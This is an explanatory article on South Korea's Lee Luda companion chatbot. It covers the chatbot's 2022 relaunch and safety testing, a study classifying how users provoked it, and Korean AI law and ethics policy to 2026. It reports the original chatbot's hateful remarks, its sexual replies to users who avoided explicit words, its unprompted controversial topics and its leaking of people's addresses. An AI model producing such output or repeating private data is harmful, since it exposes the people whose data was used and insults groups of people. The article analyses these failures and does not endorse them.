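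### Lee Luda 2.0

Kim was already preparing to bring the chatbot back in August 2021, when he told Chae that for some users it had been "the only friend that loved them". Scatter Lab officially released Lee Luda 2.0 on its own app, Nutty, on 27 October 2022. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* describes the changes.

A language model called Luda Gen1 now generated each reply, instead of the chatbot copying sentences people had written from a response database. Scatter Lab said that this fundamentally prevented the chatbot from sending such sentences, but language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. The company also pseudonymised the personal information in that data, which reduces the harm if the model repeats any of it.

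Engineers could no longer delete bad replies in advance, but Scatter Lab added a model to detect abusive messages and penalties for users who sent them, both based on its ethics checklist. It also planned to monitor for new problem keywords.

In a trial from 4 to 23 October, the company checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56 per cent of them safe, against a target of 99 per cent. At that rate, about one reply in 227 is unsafe, and if each of the first version's 210,000 daily users had received ten replies a day, some 9,000 of those replies would have been unsafe. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary conversation, whereas the screenshots of January 2021 often came from users trying to provoke the chatbot.

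Scatter Lab also reported that people talked to the new model about 40 per cent more per week than to its predecessor and took about 85 per cent more screenshots. These are good results for a companion app, but they measure users' attachment rather than their safety.

### Telling a tester from a friend

A system that detects and penalises abuse has to distinguish hostile users from friendly ones, and records of the original chatbot suggest that this is difficult. In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled each of the 639 fan-forum conversations by its type and by what, if anything, the user was testing. Some users got sexual replies while avoiding explicit words. Penalties for users can't prevent other failures, such as when the chatbot brought up a controversial subject unprompted or gave out private information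 when someone asked for an address to order chicken.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, turned these conversations into a test for language models. They removed 30 that the labellers had not agreed on, converted the other 609 screenshots to text and paid a worker to correct the text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 each conversation with the title of the user's post and asked it, without worked examples, to choose one of six conversation types and one of six purposes.

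| Purpose of the user | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test | 300 |
| Testing the technology, for example with typos or repetition | 109 |
| Drawing out opinions on social issues | 70 |
| Simulated dating or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

GPT-4 identified the type of conversation correctly in 52 per cent of cases and the purpose in only 38 per cent. Answering "no test" every time would have given the correct purpose in 49 per cent. GPT-4 did worse because it labelled conversations as tests when the human labellers had not. It also tended to misclassify attempts to draw out hate speech or political opinions as technical tests.

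These figures do not measure Scatter Lab's own purpose-built detector, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The human labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three labellers scored 0.60 when labelling purpose. But a detector that made GPT-4's mistakes would lead to penalties for many people who were only chatting, and would let some provocations through as harmless experiments.

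### For and against voluntary standards

Eom Yeol, the ministry's AI policy officer, told the August 2022 forum that companies' own efforts were crucial for building AI that the public could trust "without hindering innovation". There is a good practical argument for this, since a company can revise its checklist whenever its product changes. A detailed law on response databases would soon have been out of date, because Scatter Lab replaced stored replies with generated ones in less than two years. The company's safety target for the chatbot's speech and its detector for abuse by users also went beyond what the PIPC had required.

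The voluntary approach may have achieved little of this. By 2022 Scatter Lab had lost its product, paid a penalty and been sued by its users, so it could hardly relaunch the same persona without showing that something had changed. A company that has not had a scandal has much less reason to spend money on a checklist. Scatter Lab was in that position in December 2020, when the AI Ethics Standards made no visible difference to the launch. The company also set its own safety target and judged for itself whether it had met it.

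The government feared that rules would hold the industry back, but its own strategy offered little evidence for this. The strategy cited a survey from December 2020 in which respondents thought that AI needed government regulation to develop safely and did not think regulation would impede the technology. In another survey, companies' most common worry about AI was legal responsibility for its decisions, at 23 per cent. A voluntary checklist cannot settle who is liable when AI causes harm, though it can help companies avoid causing it. Even so, the government promised to change the law only in ways that preserved companies' autonomy. Cha, in *AI Ethics Triggered by 'Iruda'... Current Status of Overseas Regulations*, judged the approach closer to the American model of self-regulation than to the European model.

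### What the ministry had delivered by 2025

The ministry carried out the softer tasks fairly promptly. By May 2023 it had self-checklists for planners and operators, and companies had tried them on chatbots, writing tools and video. Developers were using guides for public services, medicine and self-driving cars, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*. The ethics forum was in its second year.

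By 2023 the ministry was responding to ChatGPT. That year it adopted a follow-up plan, again non-binding, that cited the hopes and fears surrounding generative AI, according to the OECD's *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry carried the Standards forward in the draft of new ethics principles it released in May 2026, Digital Today reported.

Progress on impact assessment is less clear. In 2024 the ministry carried out a technology impact assessment of "Safe and Trustworthy AI", covering AI for healthcare, humanoid robots and the brain. It used two expert groups and surveys of 125 experts and 1,000 citizens, according to the OECD's entry on *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략*. Technology impact assessments look at emerging technologies, whereas the strategy had promised the social impact assessments of Article 56, which look at services people already use and so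 would suit a chatbot with several hundred thousand teenage users.

The duty to notify users of high-risk AI required legislation and took effect only with the AI Basic Act in January 2026, just after the strategy's timetable had ended.

The government had also aimed to rank fifth internationally for responsible use of AI, tenth for a trustworthy society and third for cyber safety by 2025. The first target was ambitious, since the consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked South Korea 21st of 34 countries for responsible use in 2020. The government does not appear to have reported whether it met any of these targets. The World Bank described the country as an emerging global leader in trustworthy AI, but largely because of its digital infrastructure, industry and rapid adoption of 5G.

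## From calls for legislation to the AI Basic Act

On 24 December 2020, the day after Lee Luda's launch, the government set out 30 legal and regulatory tasks for AI in its *Roadmap for AI Laws, Institutions and Regulations* (2020). A group of 40 academics and lawyers had worked on the plan that year. Eighteen of the tasks were meant to promote AI and twelve to prevent harm. The roadmap's examples of bias came from abroad and included a hiring tool at Amazon and an American program for predicting crime.

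The government preferred voluntary rules and did not include a general AI law among the 30 tasks. It argued that regulating algorithms directly would discourage companies from developing them and so reduce the benefits of AI. Companies would instead check their own algorithms under guidelines due in late 2021, and the government would amend the law from 2023 if necessary. It planned to set technical standards for high-risk AI in late 2022, possibly including a compulsory emergency stop switch. It put off harder questions until 2023 or later, such as who should pay when AI causes harm and whether an AI system could be a legal person.

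### Law instead of goodwill

Civic groups wanted binding rules much sooner. On 13 January 2021, the day after Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot, Minbyun (Lawyers for a Democratic Society), People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Progressive Network Center and the Information Rights Research Institute issued a joint statement. According to Choi, they wrote that ethical compliance "should not rely on goodwill" and that society needed clear legal norms to control AI.

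The groups blamed the government as well as Scatter Lab. They had opposed the 2020 amendments that let companies use pseudonymised information without consent. According to *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021), they accused the government of caring only about the "big data industry" when it pushed for them. The Lee Luda case is an imperfect example of what they opposed, because the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had broken even the relaxed rules. But the amendments gave the company a defence to try in court.

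Opponents of early legislation argued mainly that it would burden young companies. A start-up that cannot pay lawyers to interpret a vague new duty, as a large company can, may have to abandon its product. Even the existing privacy law worried the industry. After the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab, Shin & Kim expected considerable regulatory risk for companies that train AI on unstructured data such as chats.

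The burden of a law would have depended on what it required. Scatter Lab had already run a six-month trial, so a duty to test the chatbot's replies about minorities during it would have added little to the company's costs. Lawmakers would have found it harder to decide what counted as passing, since no chatbot avoids offensive replies entirely.

### The petition to the Human Rights Commission

On 3 February 2021 the four groups and a coalition that campaigns for an anti-discrimination law petitioned the National Human Rights Commission of Korea. Ock (2021) reports in *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda* that the petition covered the chatbot's prejudiced language as well as the misuse of data. The groups asked the Commission to recommend compensation for the victims and five policy changes, which Lee lists in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence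 Technology*.

| Change the groups wanted | What followed |
|---|---|
| Effective impact assessments, and audits | The AI Basic Act tells companies to "make efforts" to assess high-impact AI |
| An Equality Act as a basis for regulating discrimination by AI | Not passed by the time the AI Basic Act took effect |
| A right to refuse profiling and automated decisions | A 2023 amendment to PIPA, for fully automated decisions with a significant effect |
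| New rules on pseudonymised information and consent, with remedies | The Supreme Court and the National Assembly gave companies more freedom in 2025 and 2026 |
| Guidelines for companies that use AI | Checklists from the PIPC and the ministry |

The groups cannot take much credit for the two changes closest to their demands, because the government had already planned both the guidelines and the right to challenge automated decisions in its 2020 roadmap.

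The Commission dismissed the petition on 30 July. Lee's *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech as It Is Not a Person"* reports that the Commission said it could not investigate the chatbot's hate speech because Lee Luda "is not a person". The Commission also declined to investigate whether the ministry, the PIPC and other public bodies had failed to protect people. The groups called the decision unfair and suspected that the Commission wanted to avoid an investigation.

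The Commission did have limited powers. Its founding Act, in the version that UNHCR publishes, lets people complain about human rights violations by public bodies, but about private companies only for discrimination, so the Commission could not investigate Scatter Lab's privacy violations. Its reason for ignoring the chatbot's hateful remarks is less convincing, because Scatter Lab is a legal person and the Act covers discrimination by companies.

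It could have given a better reason. The Act defines discrimination mainly as treating someone worse in employment, education or the supply of goods and services. A lesbian user whom the chatbot insulted might have argued that she had received worse service than other people. A remark about lesbians to a heterosexual user would be much harder to fit into that definition. APC's *Controversial Cases on AI in Republic of Korea*, which predates the AI Basic Act, likewise notes that South Korea had laws against discrimination by sex, disability and age, but nothing to restrict AI bias against a group when no specific person was the target.

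The Commission considered taking up the case as a policy issue instead. In May 2022 it recommended a set of AI guidelines to the prime minister and several other officials, including the minister of science and ICT. The guidelines included a ban on discrimination, human rights impact assessments and rules graded by risk, Cho reported in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*. The petition may have encouraged this work, but the Commission was already interested in the subject. In 2020 it had responded to a November 2019 bill to promote the industry by urging the National Assembly to put human rights protections into AI legislation, Park reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*.

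### From the first bills to the Act

The 2019 bill never passed, but members of the next National Assembly (2020–2024) introduced many others. On 1 July 2021, seven weeks after the government published its Trustworthy AI Strategy, Assembly member Jung Pil-mo proposed a law on fostering AI and creating a "foundation for trust". The full title of the AI Basic Act contains the same phrase. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven bills into one, which would have allowed new AI products first and regulated them afterwards. Civic groups objected to that principle, and the merged bill got no further. Twelve AI bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024, according to the editorial *Is South Korea interested in artificial intelligence at the national level?*

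Shin & Kim wrote in June 2023 that ChatGPT's arrival had made the discussion of AI more active, and that South Koreans were debating ethics and high-risk AI while the United States and the EU considered regulation. The following month the National Assembly's research service opened a briefing on AI, *이슈와 논점* (2023), with ChatGPT and a public statement on the risk of human extinction. It also cited a public database in which reported AI incidents and controversies had risen from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021.

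The new Assembly took about seven months to pass a law. The law combined 19 bills, five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, according to Shin & Kim. On 17 December 2024, members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee still disagreed about the law's scope and copyright in training data, and some objected to a clause on fact-finding investigations. The ministry replied that further legislation could follow, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

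Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Information Rights Research Institute, thought this was too fast. Her organisation had signed the January 2021 statement. In an interview with Kim for *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), she objected that the ministry and industry had led the process without enough discussion with civil society and information rights experts.

### How much Lee Luda had to do with it

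The clearest written link between the chatbot and later legislation is the Trustworthy AI Strategy, in which the government cited Lee Luda and proposed a duty of notification that later entered the AI Basic Act. There is much less evidence that the chatbot influenced the bills themselves. Jung's bill came soon after the controversy and used the language of trust, but the strategy and the EU's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act could explain both its timing and its wording.

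Some commentary overstates the controversy's influence on policy. Cha wrote in May 2021 that South Korea had established basic principles of AI ethics following the incident, but those principles predated it. It is also easy to overstate the controversy's role in the AI Basic Act, because a scandal is more memorable than a list of 30 tasks.

The contents of the Act point to other causes. When it passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) highlighted a national AI committee, a safety research institute, and support for research, training data and data centres, along with rules on high-impact and generative AI. The 2020 roadmap had no separate category for generative AI, so the generative AI rules probably owe more to ChatGPT than to Lee Luda, which copied its replies from a database. Like the EU's law, the Act sets stricter duties for certain uses. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도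 내 한계*, describes the Act as a mixture of the European model, which stresses basic rights, and the American model, which stresses industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

Lee Luda gave South Koreans a local example of harm while their government was citing foreign ones, and this probably helped supporters of a law in 2021. But the Assembly would very likely have passed an AI law in 2024 even without the controversy.

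### Applying the Act to the chatbot of 2020

The Act's duties fall on AI business operators, companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Scatter Lab did both, but most of the duties apply only to certain kinds of AI. The table compares the main duties with the original Lee Luda, using the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) version of the Act and the enforcement decree that took effect with it in January 2026.

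| Duty | AI it covers | Would it have applied to Lee Luda? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users beforehand that a service uses AI | High-impact or generative | Doubtful |
| Label what the AI produces | Generative | Doubtful |
| Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | High-impact | No |
| Identify and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents | Trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | No |

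The first two are in doubt because of the chatbot's design. The Act defines generative AI as a system that produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The original Lee Luda selected sentences that real people had written, so Scatter Lab could have argued that the chatbot generated nothing. That argument would fail for the version relaunched in 2022, which composes its own replies. This result is odd because the original version, which sent strangers' messages word for word, posed the greater privacy risk.

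Even if the original chatbot counted as generative, the decree makes an exception for services that obviously use AI, and Scatter Lab advertised Lee Luda as "Your First AI Friend".

The AI Basic Act treats AI as high-impact if it can seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a field the Act lists, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, lending or the assessment of school pupils. Companionship is not a listed field, even if many teenagers use chatbots for it. If it were, Scatter Lab would have had to prepare an explanation of its training data, as far as technically possible.

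Lee Luda was also far too small for the safety duties to apply. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. With 400 million parameters and perhaps 100 billion tokens in its 400 gigabytes of data, one pass would have needed 6 × (4 × 10⁸) × 10¹¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Even ten passes would have used only about 1/40,000 of the threshold. The amount of computing used in training roughly indicates how capable a model is, but it has little to do with whether the model insults people or whose messages it was trained on.

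The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about US$20,000), less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid under PIPA. Companies can be fined for failing to notify users, ignoring an order from the ministry or, if they are foreign companies of a certain size, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, but it can order a company to stop or correct them only if the company has broken one of the Act's duties. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest a company could be fined is late January 2027.

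The Act therefore addresses almost none of what went wrong in 2021. PIPA covers the use of private messages for training, the names and addresses in replies, and the collection of children's data without a guardian's consent. Neither law sets a standard for what a companion chatbot says about minorities or requires its maker to protect the persona from sexual harassment. Other laws might apply to a particular reply, such as one that defamed a real person, but they would not require a company to test its chatbot before launch.

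Critics disagree about how strict the law should be, but both sides fault its design. Kim and Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argue in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that the Act defines AI too broadly and that its labelling rules, computing threshold and reporting on high-impact AI create paperwork rather than real accountability. The Lee Luda case supports their point about accountability, since a company could have met every duty in the Act and still released the chatbot. But the Act would have required so little of Scatter Lab that the case does not support the fear of a heavy burden.

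Chang wants stronger rights for "affected persons", people whom an AI system affects even if they never use it. In her view, the Act's biggest flaw is that it exempts hospitals, employers and others that use AI on such people. That exemption would not have applied to Scatter Lab, which made and ran its own system. More relevant to Scatter Lab is her proposal to give people a right to know that a company has trained AI on their data and to opt out. This could have protected the partners and friends whose messages someone else had uploaded. But to notify them, the company would have had to identify them, which would itself have intruded on their privacy.

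### The ethics principles of 2026

The government returned to Lee Luda's other failures in the non-binding national AI ethics principles it announced on 24 August 2026, which succeed the AI Ethics Standards of 2020. The ministry and KISDI had begun work on the principles in December 2025, with nine experts advising on the direction and eight writing the draft. Digital Today reported that ministries and other bodies had issued so many separate guidelines that companies could be confused about how they related to each other.

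The principles rest on three core values, which are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. The seven guidelines for putting them into practice are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The draft that the government opened for comment in May had six guidelines and did not include accountability. The final version calls for companies and others involved to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and to ensure that victims get effective redress.

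An appendix to the *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* gives separate advice to providers, users and the government. Much of it would have suited Lee Luda:

- Providers should check during development and operation whether their AI encourages discrimination, hatred or prejudice, and correct any problems they find.
- They should prepare for foreseeable misuse and make sure that users cannot easily get round the safeguards.
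- Users should not enter other people's private conversations into an AI system in a way that violates their privacy.

The last point would make customers of Science of Love partly responsible for their partners' privacy, a responsibility that the PIPC's case against Scatter Lab largely did not address. The government also recognises that developers cannot remove bias entirely and that its effects depend on context.

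The government issued the principles under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, but they have no legal force, and the appendix must not be read as adding new duties. As in 2020, the government left conflicts between the principles to be resolved through discussion. A company that wanted more natural conversation and a critic who wanted stricter filtering would each find support in the text.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that the principles were a broad declaration of values with "no sanctions for not following them" (*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). He thought individual industries and companies should write more concrete codes because ethical problems differ greatly between services. An industry official expected the principles to have little practical effect because companies developing AI "obviously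 need to do" these things anyway. If so, a legal duty to do some of them would require little extra of a responsible company. The government plans to publish case-based guidance and sector-specific checklists, which companies will again use to assess themselves.
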